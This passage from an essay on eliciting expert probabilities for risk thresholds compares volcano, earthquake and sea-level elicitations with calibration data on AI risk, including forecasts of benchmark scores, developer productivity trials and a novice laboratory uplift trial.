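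By 2018, a moderator would email the monitoring team to ask for a best guess, a minimum and a maximum. At least eight people had to answer, including a geologist, a geophysicist and a geochemist. The moderator pooled the answers without performance weights and used the 84th percentile, a deliberately cautious choice, to calculate the hourly risk of death at various distances from the vent. If the risk was above 1 in 100,000, the head of volcanology had to approve the work. Above 1 in 10,000, a director had to approve it as well, and above 1 in 1,000 nobody could go.

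This is the closest precedent for a capability threshold, because managers had agreed in advance what would happen at each level. Volcanologists estimated the probability, while managers decided how much risk was acceptable and consulted the institute's board about the upper limit. Managers started from the risks that other industries accept for their workers, so outsiders could see the reasoning behind the limits.

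On December 2, 2019, the team put the chance of an eruption reaching beyond the vent area in the next four weeks at 8 to 14 percent. The next day, GeoNet's *Whakaari/White Island* (2019), a bulletin from the institute's monitoring programme, reported bursts of gas, steam and mud and an unchanged public alert level of 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. On December 9, the volcano erupted and killed 22 people.

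The eruption does not prove that the forecast was too low. About one in nine calibrated forecasts of 11 percent should end in an eruption. The team had also put the chance at roughly four to seven times the long-run rate, so it had recognised that the danger was higher than usual. But one eruption cannot show whether the team should have said 10 percent or 50 percent.

It is easier to criticise how the forecast was used than how accurate it was. Fourteen percent in four weeks is about 2 chances in 10,000 per hour. At that risk, the institute's rules would have required its own staff to get a director's approval to work at the vent. The risk would have been lower farther away, where tourists walked, but the institute did not use these calculations to advise on public access. Three years earlier, the public could visit a volcanic area that staff had been told to avoid. The Business Standard's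 *Why New Zealand's volcano alerts aren't forecasts* explains that alert level 2 was not enough to stop regular tours, and that the level describes current activity, not the chance of an eruption.

After the eruption, the team forecast the likelihood of another within the next 24 hours. GNS Science's *Latest calculations show "medium likelihood" of Whakaari/White Island eruption* (2019) gave the first of these forecasts, and the institute updated them in a series of bulletins, including Deligne's *Whakaari/White Island likelihood of future eruption* (2019).

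| Forecast made on | Chance of an eruption within 24 hours |
|---|---|
| December 11 | 40–60% |
| December 12 | 50–60% |
| December 14 | 35–50% |
| December 15 | 30–45% |
| December 18 | 20–40% |

No further eruption had occurred by December 18. The chance of no eruption during the first four of these forecasts was about 14 percent using the low end of each range and about 4 percent using the high end. This suggests that the team was overestimating the danger, though one quiet week is weak evidence. Deligne acknowledged that the figures might seem high, and explained that several processes could still cause an eruption and were all hard to forecast.

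Caution may also have raised the estimates, since rescuers' lives depended on them. A volcanologist will regret saying 10 percent before a fatal eruption more than saying 50 percent before a quiet day. An AI company's employees are under pressure to give lower estimates instead, but regularly scoring their forecasts would help to expose bias in either direction.

### Earthquakes and discussion without scores

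Engineers who design a nuclear plant need to know how strongly the ground at the site could shake. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute each estimated the hazard at plants in the eastern United States, and their results differed widely. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), chaired by Robert Budnitz, looked for the reasons and concluded in 1997 that many of the pitfalls came from procedure rather than science.

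The SSHAC procedure is meant to represent the range of views that a well-informed expert could defend. It has four levels, and the more demanding ones usually involve three workshops. At the first, participants identify the important questions and the available data. At the second, supporters of rival models argue for them and answer challenges. At the third, evaluators present their preliminary conclusions about the models, which they revise after criticism. The evaluators are supposed to set aside their own favourite theories, and independent reviewers follow the work from the beginning.

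SSHAC does not score experts on seed questions. Aspinall groups Budnitz's approach with methods in which experts interact and analysts then combine their judgements by a simple rule, typically equal weights. There is a good case for this, because very strong shaking at a particular site is so rare that nobody can test a forecast of it directly. A structured debate can also expose a bad model in a way that a score on ten questions can't, and an expert's written reasons let a regulator see what the answer depends on.

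Discussion cannot show whether the whole panel is overconfident, because everyone may have learned from the same papers. Equal weights also let one extreme estimate dominate the average. Suppose nine experts put the yearly chance of dangerous shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a tenth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The average is about 1.1 in 10,000, roughly eleven times the majority's figure. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, the tenth expert's estimate alone pushes the average over it. A panel could both examine that expert's reasons, as SSHAC would, and check how well the expert had done on other questions, as the classical model would.

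New Zealand revised its national seismic hazard model in 2022. Engineers and planners use the model when deciding how strong buildings need to be. Its developers combined competing models of earthquakes and shaking, and used expert judgement to decide how much weight to give each one.

Weights of this kind are harder to test than a volcanologist's forecast, because nobody will ever observe that the correct weight for a model was 0.3. An organiser can still ask the same experts how many earthquakes above a certain size will occur next year, or how strongly a recent earthquake shook a particular station, and score their answers. But an expert who predicts ordinary earthquakes well may not be good at choosing between theories of very large ones.

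### Frequent events and short deadlines

Volcanologists could check their forecasts at Montserrat and Whakaari because the volcanoes were active, sensors recorded their behaviour, and panels met repeatedly. Whakaari had at least 250 eruptions between 1976 and 2000, of which 45 affected the area beyond the crater complex. The Montserrat committee judged similar scenarios at successive meetings, so it built up a record of forecasts.

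Short forecast periods matter as much as frequent events for checking a panel's probabilities. Suppose a panel puts the chance of an eruption at 10 percent for each period. If that figure is right, 30 quiet periods in a row would occur only about 4 percent of the time. Observing 30 periods takes a little over two years if each lasts four weeks, and 30 years if each lasts a year.

Campi Flegrei, a large volcanic crater beside Naples, has neither advantage, because it last erupted in 1538. In 2015, Andrea Bevilacqua and colleagues used expert judgement to map where a new vent might open there. They compared several ways of weighting the same experts, including the classical model, equal weights and a score that rewards best guesses close to the truth. In one area in the centre and east, the probability per square kilometre was about six times the baseline for the whole crater. Comparing the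 schemes shows how much the map depends on the weights, but it may be centuries before an eruption helps to show which map was best.

Organisers can at least prepare before a crisis. Tadini (2023) describes a rehearsal for Piton de la Fournaise, a volcano on the French island of Réunion, in which 28 experts from nine countries met online in April 2021. They imagined lava breaking out in an inhabited area and estimated quantities such as how long the lava would take to reach a critical location. Organisers can use a rehearsal to write and test their questions, which the Montserrat team did not have time to do.

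Monitoring data can also replace some expert judgment. *Automated Eruption Forecasting at Frequently Active Volcanoes Using Bayesian Networks* (2022) combines data with expert elicitation to forecast eruptions at Ruapehu, another New Zealand volcano. A newer model for Whakaari uses patterns in gas emissions and other observations. According to Earth Sciences New Zealand's *New tool can forecast eruptions when volcano data goes offline*, the model would have given useful forecasts for two of three past eruptions even without any sensors on the island.

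The classical model has long been used in this field. *SEJ applications* (2022), a list of studies on Cooke's website, contains 31 publications on natural hazards and one on information security.

New Zealand's volcano forecasts for staff safety are not generally publicised (Whitehead 2022, *Supplementary material for NZJG-2021-0047*). GNS Science had been eliciting probabilities for Whakaari for almost seven years when the volcano erupted in 2019. Publishing those probabilities with their deadlines and outcomes would show outsiders far more about the team's calibration than the forecast for December 2019 does.

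## Expert disagreement about ice sheets and climate

Most of the glaciologists who estimate how much ice Greenland and Antarctica will lose by 2100 will not live to see whether they were right, whereas a volcanologist who forecasts an eruption within four weeks soon learns whether it happened.

Experts also hold rival theories about how ice sheets work. An ice sheet gains ice from snowfall. It loses ice when the surface melts and runs off, and when glaciers discharge ice into the sea. Discharge is hard to predict, partly because floating ice shelves hold back the glaciers behind them. According to one disputed theory, marine ice cliff instability, the tall cliffs left behind after a shelf breaks up would collapse under their own weight, one after another. The first computer model to include this process projected that Antarctica would add about 105 centimetres to sea level by 2100. *Ice Sheet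 and Climate Processes Driving the Uncertainty in Projections* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) reports that newer simulations give a 95th percentile of only 60 centimetres.

### The first survey

For *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise*, Bamber and Aspinall (2013) invited 26 leading experts in 2010. Fourteen answered, and 13 of them answered the same questions again in 2012. The experts gave quantiles for how fast the Greenland, West Antarctic and East Antarctic ice sheets would each be raising sea level in 2100. Bamber and Aspinall weighted the experts with the classical model, using only four seed questions, and acknowledged that more would have been better.

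The pooled median for the three ice sheets combined was 5.4 millimetres a year, with a 5 percent chance of 17.6 or more. To convert this rate into a total, Bamber and Aspinall assumed that it rose linearly from 0.9 millimetres a year in 2010. The average is then about 3.2 millimetres a year, which adds up to roughly 28 centimetres over 90 years. Their published median was 29 centimetres, with a 90 percent range of 10 to 84.

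They also asked whether the recent ice loss was part of a long-term trend or a natural fluctuation. With equal weights, the panel put the chance of a long-term trend at about 60 percent in both years. With performance weights, the figure was 34 percent in 2010 and 50 percent in 2012. In 2010, the panel therefore seemed to favor a long-term trend under equal weights and a natural fluctuation under performance weights.

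### The critique and the reply

De Vries and van de Wal (2015) reanalysed the answers in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise* and objected that the experts had never estimated the total rise. Bamber and Aspinall had to construct it by fitting a curve with a long upper tail to three numbers for each ice sheet. The curve's shape depends on its lowest possible value, which no expert had given. When de Vries and van de Wal calculated the value that fitted all three numbers exactly, the 95 percent quantile for total rise went up from 84 to 117 centimetres. When they instead assumed that each ice sheet could lower sea level by at most 3 millimetres a year, it was 70. They concluded that anything from 70 to 120 centimetres was consistent with the experts' answers.

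They also thought that performance weights hid how much the experts disagreed. The high estimates for Antarctica came from a few people who happened to have large weights. De Vries and van de Wal treated all experts equally and fitted a curve to the spread of their answers at each quantile. The median view then put the 95 percent quantile at 53 centimetres, and the middle half of views ranged from 38 to 77.

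Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on “How to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, replied that this amounted to averaging the experts' quantiles, a method that often scores badly for accuracy on seed questions. They also corrected the critique's claim that the weights depended on the experts' ratings of their own expertise.

The reply is right about the 53 centimetres. An expert whose own 95 percent quantile is 120 centimetres might see a 20 percent chance of more than 53. An expert whose quantile is 30 centimetres can't fully offset this, because their estimate of that chance can't go below zero. The panel's average chance of exceeding 53 centimetres is therefore probably well above 5 percent.

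But the reply does not resolve the first objection. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke explained that their software fitted the curves without anyone having to choose a lowest value, and accepted that other fits were possible, but the software's default setting is still an assumption that no expert made. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections* found a similar problem with Antarctica, where projections depended considerably on how analysts converted experts' answers into distributions, especially in the tails.

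De Vries and van de Wal (2016) pointed out in their rejoinder, *Response to commentary by J. L. Bamber, W. P. Aspinall*, that only five of the 13 experts had more than a negligible weight. They also reported that they could not reproduce the published pooled figures from the published answers, even with equal weights. The mismatch may be their own error, because they expected the equal-weight figures to be simple averages of the experts' answers, whereas the classical model averages whole distributions. Their best suggestion was that Bamber and Aspinall should also have asked the experts for the total rise, as a check on the calculation.

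Equal weighting can produce higher estimates than performance weighting. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) mentions a follow-on study that asked nine experts about 3°C of warming by 2100. Performance weighting gave weight to only two of them, and their pooled median was 31 centimetres, with a 95th percentile of 72. An equal-weight average of all nine distributions gave 58 and 112.

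### Twenty-two experts and sixteen seed questions

The 2019 study was much more careful than the first survey. Bamber, Aspinall, Cooke and two colleagues held two-day workshops near London and in Washington in early 2018, with 22 experts and 16 seed questions. They asked how much each process on each ice sheet would add to sea level by a given date, so they no longer had to convert rates into totals. They still had to add up the contributions themselves.

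The analysts excluded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the definitions or the baseline. Of the remaining 20, eight had a statistical accuracy above 0.01 and received some weight, six from the American workshop and two from the European one. The analysts chose this low cut-off partly so that both workshops would be represented. The cut-off that maximised the pool's score would have left only two experts with any weight.

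The experts considered one future in which warming reaches 2°C above pre-industrial levels in 2100 and stays there, and another in which it reaches 5°C. The table gives their pooled estimates of the ice sheets' contribution to sea level since 2000, in centimetres.

| Year | 2°C, median | 2°C, 95% quantile | 5°C, median | 5°C, 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 10 | 27 | 12 | 38 |
| 2100 | 26 | 81 | 51 | 178 |
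| 2200 | 72 | 231 | 130 | 750 |
| 2300 | 120 | 426 | 225 | 988 |

Sea level also rises because warming oceans expand and mountain glaciers melt. With these and other contributions included, the median estimate of total rise by 2100 was 69 centimetres with 2°C of warming and 111 centimetres with 5°C. The 95th percentile estimates were 126 and 238 centimetres.

The high end of the estimates depends heavily on whether bad outcomes occur together. The analysts asked experts, for example, how likely Greenland's runoff was to exceed their own 95th percentile for it if its discharge had exceeded their 95th percentile for discharge. If the two were independent, the answer would be 5 percent, but one expert said 70 percent. The usual correlation model, based on the normal distribution, would miss such a link because it treats extreme values as nearly independent.

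Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024), in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, recalculated the results for 5°C of warming. The chance that the ice sheets alone add more than 2 metres to sea level by 2100 was 1 percent if the processes were independent and 4.8 percent with the links the experts described. A planner who accepted a 2 percent risk would find the first result acceptable and the second unacceptable, although both use the same ranges.

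### What the weights changed

The mean is the fairest basis for comparing different weights, because linking the processes widens the distribution without changing its mean. The table gives the ice sheets' mean contribution to sea level by 2100, in centimetres, from the supplement to the 2019 study. These figures leave out about 8 centimetres that the ice sheets would add if they kept losing ice at the rate of 2000 to 2010.

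| Pool | 2°C | 5°C |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 experts, equal weights | 34 | 86 |
| Eight experts, equal weights | 25 | 63 |
| Eight experts, performance weights | 24 | 59 |
| Two most accurate experts, performance weights | 27 | 56 |

The weights given to the eight experts hardly matter. Nearly all of the difference comes from excluding the other twelve, whose estimates must have averaged roughly 100 centimetres for 5°C of warming. The seed questions showed that these twelve were poor at judging their uncertainty, not that they were wrong about ice sheets. The equal-weight pool of all 20 had an acceptable accuracy score of 0.13, compared with 0.63 for the performance-weighted eight. Planners mainly concerned about flooding could reasonably use the higher sea-level estimate.

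The pool also depends a good deal on experts 3 and 14, who together have 58 percent of the weight. For 5°C of warming by 2100, expert 3's mean was 79 centimetres, expert 14's was 43, and the pooled mean was 59.

Bamber and colleagues describe the result as very robust to the loss of any one expert. Removing expert 3 moved the pool by 0.44 in relative entropy, removing expert 14 moved it by 0.35, and removing anyone else moved it by at most 0.18. These shifts are small compared with the differences between most experts and the equal-weight pool, which ranged from 0.9 to 2.3. But expert 3 differed from the equal-weight pool by only 0.40, about as much as the pool moved when that expert was removed.

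### What the experts disagreed about

The experts also explained their reasoning, which shows where they disagreed. Eighteen of the 22 thought that Greenland's recent losses were largely or entirely due to outside causes such as warming. For West Antarctica, seven favoured natural fluctuations, seven favoured outside causes, and eight gave both equal weight.

In 2022, Bamber and colleagues traced the spread in the projections to individual processes. For 2100 with 2°C of warming, the largest uncertainties were in Greenland's runoff, with a 90 percent range from almost nothing to 36 centimetres, and West Antarctica's discharge, with a range from zero to 42 centimetres. The runoff range surprised them because scientists consider surface melting fairly well understood. But in one comparison, runoff differed by a factor of three between models given the same climate data.

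In 2019, Greenland lost more than twice as much ice as in an average year between 2003 and 2018, mainly because of runoff. This gives slight support to the experts who took runoff seriously, but one year can't show the trend. Measurements in 2050 will be a better check, and will also help show whether the language models in Lorenz and Fritz's rerun were right to expect a smaller rise. The pooled medians of 10 and 12 centimetres require ice loss to average about three times its rate in 2000 to 2010.

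### How the IPCC used the figures

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, kept the elicited figures separate from its main projection in its sixth assessment report, published in 2021. It showed them next to projections from models that include cliff collapse and from models limited to processes it understood with medium confidence. It shaded the elicited and cliff-collapse projections lightly to mark them as low-confidence. It also showed the results of a 2020 survey in which sea-level experts estimated the total rise directly.

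For very high emissions, the IPCC gave a likely range of 63 to 101 centimetres of total sea-level rise by 2100. When it included processes in which it had low confidence, the upper end was 160 centimetres. It warned that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres.

The IPCC attributed the spread between the projections to "deep uncertainty", which arises when experts can't agree on the right model of a system. Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, explain that the IPCC aimed to preserve both quantifiable and unquantifiable uncertainty. Kurowicka and colleagues object to the label, calling it a fig leaf for returning to unstructured guesswork. In their view, probabilities always express somebody's uncertainty, so analysts can elicit and test them even when theories conflict.

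The IPCC's approach suits a report with many different readers. An engineer designing a park can use the main projection, while one designing a nuclear plant can look at the low-confidence figures. But the approach leaves engineers to decide how likely the high figures are.

### Studies that kept experts apart

Some climate researchers have published each expert's answers separately. In 1995, Granger Morgan and David Keith reported interviews with 16 leading American climate scientists. One question concerned climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Most of the scientists' best estimates were between roughly 2 and 4°C, but one gave a few tenths of a degree, with a very narrow range. Including that answer in an average would have slightly lowered the combined estimate and hidden that one respected scientist rejected the prevailing theory.

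Kirsten Zickfeld and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists for a 2007 study of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. All 12 expected it to weaken as greenhouse gases increased. Eight saw a real chance that 4°C of warming by 2100 would trigger a collapse, and three of those put the chance above 40 percent. A pooled probability would hide that several experts saw almost no danger while others thought a collapse was nearly as likely as not.

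In 2009, Elmar Kriegler and colleagues reported the views of 43 scientists on five possible tipping points, including the melting of the Greenland ice sheet and the dieback of the Amazon rainforest. The scientists could give a range of probabilities, such as 10 to 40 percent, instead of a single figure. The researchers then calculated a cautious lower bound for the chance of triggering at least one of the five events. It was 16 percent for 2 to 4°C of warming and 56 percent for more than 4°C. A lower bound is useful because a government can act on it without deciding which expert is right, but it does not show how high the risk could be.

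### Whether to pool rival theories

In a 2014 paper on the use and abuse of expert elicitation, Morgan argued that it makes little sense to pool experts' judgements if they hold very different views of how the world works. He would instead run the analysis separately with each expert's judgements and see whether the differences affect the decision. If they don't, the decision can be made without resolving the disagreement.

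Calibration also may not help when experts disagree about something unprecedented. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* argues that expert probabilities are valuable when analysts can calibrate them against known data, but that such calibration is difficult for poorly understood events that nobody has observed.

Those who favour combining the experts' distributions reply that a decision eventually needs a single one. A city can build only one sea wall, and choosing its height implies some view of how likely each expert is to be right, even if the city never states it. Writing down the weight given to each expert at least lets others criticise it.

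A planner can keep the experts' distributions separate until the last step and still get one pooled answer. Suppose she calculates the expected cost of a sea wall for each expert, then takes a weighted average of the costs. The result is the same as if she had first averaged the distributions with the same weights, because an expected cost is itself an average. This doesn't work if she averages quantiles.

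In a simple hypothetical case, five glaciologists think Antarctica's ice cliffs will hold and the sea will rise by 20 to 40 centimetres, while another five think the cliffs will collapse and the sea will rise by 120 to 200 centimetres. The mean of the pooled distribution is 95 centimetres, a value that all ten consider impossible. A city can build a wall for a rise of 50, 100 or 200 centimetres, at a cost of 1, 2 or 4 billion dollars respectively. A flood would cost it 20 billion dollars.

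| Wall | Total cost if the cliffs hold | Total cost if they collapse | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 1 | 21 | 11 |
| 100 cm | 2 | 22 | 12 |
| 200 cm | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The wall designed for the average rise is the worst choice, because it costs more than the low wall and still fails if the ice cliffs collapse. The city would choose the high wall if it used the full pooled distribution, which has two peaks, instead of reducing it to a single number.

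The city can also choose a wall without knowing exactly how much weight each camp deserves, because the high wall is cheaper on average whenever the chance of collapse is above 15 percent. The ten experts could debate whether the chance is above that figure, which is easier than agreeing on the future of Antarctica.

### A rule of practice

Organisers should first publish every expert's distribution and reasons. They can use numbers in place of names, as the 2019 study did, so that experts can still speak freely. They should then run the risk model separately for each expert. If the risk is below the limit for every expert, it doesn't matter how the experts are weighted.

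If the experts disagree about whether the risk is too high, the organisers should find out why. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke wrote that two schools of thought with ranges that don't overlap would normally be a reason to go back to the experts. The organisers can ask each expert how likely the disputed theory is, and then what would happen if it were true and if it were false. In the sea-wall example, the two camps might agree on what would happen in each case. They would then disagree only about how likely the theory is, and new evidence about ice cliffs could change those estimates.

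The organisers should pool the distributions only then, and publish the result with both equal and performance weights. They should also show how it changes when they leave out each expert in turn. For the ice sheets with 5°C of warming, readers would see a mean of 59 centimetres by 2100 with the published weights, 86 with equal weights across the 20 experts, and 79 and 43 for the two most influential experts.

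SaferAI's pilot on malicious software would have benefited from the same treatment. For the hardest puzzle, its two panels' estimates average 55 percent, which matches neither panel's view. The panels disagreed about whether criminal groups could use such a model well, and researchers could study that question directly.

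## What calibration data exist for AI risk

SaferAI's two panels disagreed about whether criminals could make good use of a capable AI model. Trials that give a model to some people and not to others can partly answer such questions, and researchers have now run several. Forecasters predicted the results of some of these trials in advance, so their accuracy can be checked against the results. Older forecasts of benchmark scores are a second source of calibration data.

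The two records point in opposite directions. Experts expected too little from AI models taking tests, and too much from people using the models.

### Forecasts of test scores

The oldest record comes from the 2022 tournament of superforecasters and subject experts, which covered short-term questions as well as catastrophic risks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. Three of these were about benchmark scores in competition mathematics (MATH), exam knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY). Another was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities that the two groups gave to the actual outcomes.

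| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold medal | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The product of the experts' four probabilities was about 65 times the product of the superforecasters'. That ratio overstates the difference, because faster progress in language models raised all four results, so the four questions may be equivalent to only one or two independent ones.

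Across all 38 questions, the experts' lead disappeared and the two groups were about equally accurate. Some of the other questions were about climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that continued the existing trend.

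The institute also found that the correlations between people's short-term accuracy and their views on long-term catastrophes were all close to zero. If the same holds for AI-risk panels, weighting experts by short-term accuracy would barely change the pooled estimate of a catastrophe, and nobody could tell whether the change was an improvement.

A second test of experts' forecasts came from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the 2025 survey of biology experts and generalist forecasters. It asked when AI models would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is about troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had matched such a team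 by April 2025, within months of the survey. Models had probably also achieved a second capability covered by the study, which was performing strongly on long written questions about biological threats.

The missed date also matters for the risk estimates, because the median expert had put the yearly epidemic risk at 1.5 percent instead of 0.3 if models matched the virologists. An expert who stood by that answer should have raised the estimate on hearing about o3. A later survey suggests that people did not. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and specialists about a human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median answer was again 0.3 percent, even though the question also counted outbreaks that killed fewer than 100,000 people but caused a trillion dollars of damage.

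The two panels had different members, so this is only weak evidence. But SaferAI's method relies on the same kind of answer, so when a model reaches a level the experts have judged, organisers should ask them again.

### Developers who expected to be faster

Companies also have thresholds for automated AI research, and the closest measured outcomes come from trials of how AI affects programmers' speed. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers, who supplied 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly assigned each task, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI tools.

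The developers forecast that AI would reduce the time their tasks took by 24 percent. Economists forecast a 39 percent reduction, and machine-learning experts forecast 38 percent. In the trial, AI increased the time by 19 percent. Even afterwards, the developers believed that AI had saved them 20 percent of their time.

The slowdown was uncertain, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. METR (2025), which ran the trial, considered people's poor estimates of their own speedup a much more robust finding. All three groups of forecasters erred in the same direction, so using the trial as a seed question would have lowered everyone's score without showing much about which forecasters were better.

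A follow-up trial began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now finished tasks 18 percent faster with AI, and the 47 new ones 4 percent faster. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR (2026) thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without it, and some people declined to take part. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also discouraged people from taking part. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found speedups of 5 to 25 percent depending on the context, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample.

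Surveys are easier to run than trials, but they provide poor seed questions. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. If METR repeats the survey next March, it can compare that forecast with the new answers, but this would test whether people can predict their own opinions. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial.

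### Novices in a laboratory

The calibration data that best match a weapons threshold come from a trial by Active Site, a non-profit that tests how AI affects laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Neither group received a protocol.

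The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed them. Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues had asked their 77 respondents to predict both figures. Active Site had made its own assumptions when it decided how many participants it needed.

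| Source of the estimate | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Active Site's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| 17 virologists, median | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 respondents, median | 12% | 27% |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 30 biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. The people who knew most about laboratory work did worst, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for beginners. However, the groups were small, so the differences could be due to chance.

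The models may still have helped people in the trial. With AI, 69 percent of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent without it, and AI users generally got further through the steps. Hong and colleagues estimated afterwards that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. So few people finished all three tasks that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

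The same kind of help made a large difference on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts without AI on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert comparison. The models often did better alone than novices did using them. A September review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), also notes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

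The forecasts are the most valuable part of the Active Site project for calibration. Respondents gave ranges as well as best guesses, and Parry and colleagues scored them on 12 questions about the trial. An analyst could calculate Cooke's statistical accuracy from the same forecasts. But all 12 results came from one group of novices, so anyone who overestimated beginners would have missed several questions together.

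The 15 respondents with the best scores were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, subject experts forecast AI test scores more accurately. The choice of seed questions may therefore determine whose judgments get the most weight. People who expect rapid progress tend to score well on benchmark questions, while those who scored well on the laboratory trial doubted that novices could turn a model's advice into results. A panel judging weapons thresholds needs both kinds of question, because the risk depends on both what models can do and what novices can do with their advice.

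### Candidate seed questions

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), most companies' thresholds concern whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other resources. Anthropic's wording at the time assumed that these people had funding and up to a year, and compared the model's help with the online resources available in 2023.

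Participants in Active Site's trial had 156 hours over eight weeks. Active Site supplied the equipment and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. A real attacker would have more time but would also have to find a laboratory and avoid the police. Even this trial therefore differs in several ways from a real attack.

The table marks a candidate as close if it covers nearly the same quantity as a factor that a risk model could use. A partial match covers the right subject but with different people, conditions or units. A far match only tests knowledge of a neighbouring field.

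| Group | Candidate question | What it would test | Match | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark results | Top score on a new virology test on June 30, 2027 | Forecasting AI progress | Far | Leaves out the people using the model |
| Benchmark results | Share of unpublished hacking tasks that a named model solves | Judging what a model can do | Partial | Tasks are tidier than real attacks |
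| Uplift trials | How many of 77 novices with AI finish the three core tasks in a repeat of Active Site's trial | Judging what novices achieve with AI | Close | Supplied laboratory, few successes |
| Uplift trials | The same number for novices without AI | Judging the baseline | Close | Participants may use AI anyway |
| Uplift trials | Ratio of novices' accuracy with and without AI on new on-screen problems | Judging help with planning | Partial | No physical work |
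| Uplift trials | Change in the time developers need when they can use AI | Judging the speedup of research | Partial for automated research, far for weapons | Developers avoid working without AI |
| Incident counts | AI-assisted cyberattacks that a named database adds in early 2027 | Judging how often attacks happen | Partial | Depends on who reports them |
| Incident counts | Ransomware cases that police in one country record next year | Judging how active criminals are | Close for the number of attacks | AI's role is unknown |
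| Misuse rates | Conversations per million that a company's classifiers block next month for weapons content | Judging how often people try | Partial | Includes false alarms |
| Misuse rates | Share of 200 blocked conversations in which outside reviewers find intent to harm | Judging who the users are | Close | Reviewers have to infer intent |

Benchmark questions are cheap and plentiful, but they are the least similar to the risks that thresholds address. Trials come closer but cost more. METR (2026) estimates that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and says it took four people more than a year of focused work. Forecasts add little to that cost, so anyone who runs such a trial should collect forecast ranges from a panel before the results come in. Forecasts already exist for a repeat of the Active Site trial. After learning the results, Parry and colleagues' respondents predicted that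 7 percent of AI users would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030.

The question should be how many participants succeed in the trial, not what the "true" success rate is. With four successes among 77 people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 13 percent, so nobody could mark an answer about it right or wrong.

Misuse rates look like the best unused source of calibration data. Companies that screen conversations could count misuse attempts every month. This would bring AI forecasting closer to volcanology, where short deadlines let experts check their forecasts. Companies could also give the organiser of an elicitation last month's unpublished figures to use as questions about the past. Their own employees could not then sit on the panel, because the company would know the answers.

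### What nobody can check

There has been no AI catastrophe, so nobody can check the estimates that matter most. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI. The experts put it at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 5 percent by 2100. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, that will barely distinguish an expert who said 0.3 percent from one who said 3 percent. The biorisk study's estimates of yearly epidemic risk are no easier to tell apart. It would take about 200 years without such an epidemic to count strongly against an estimate of 1.5 percent.

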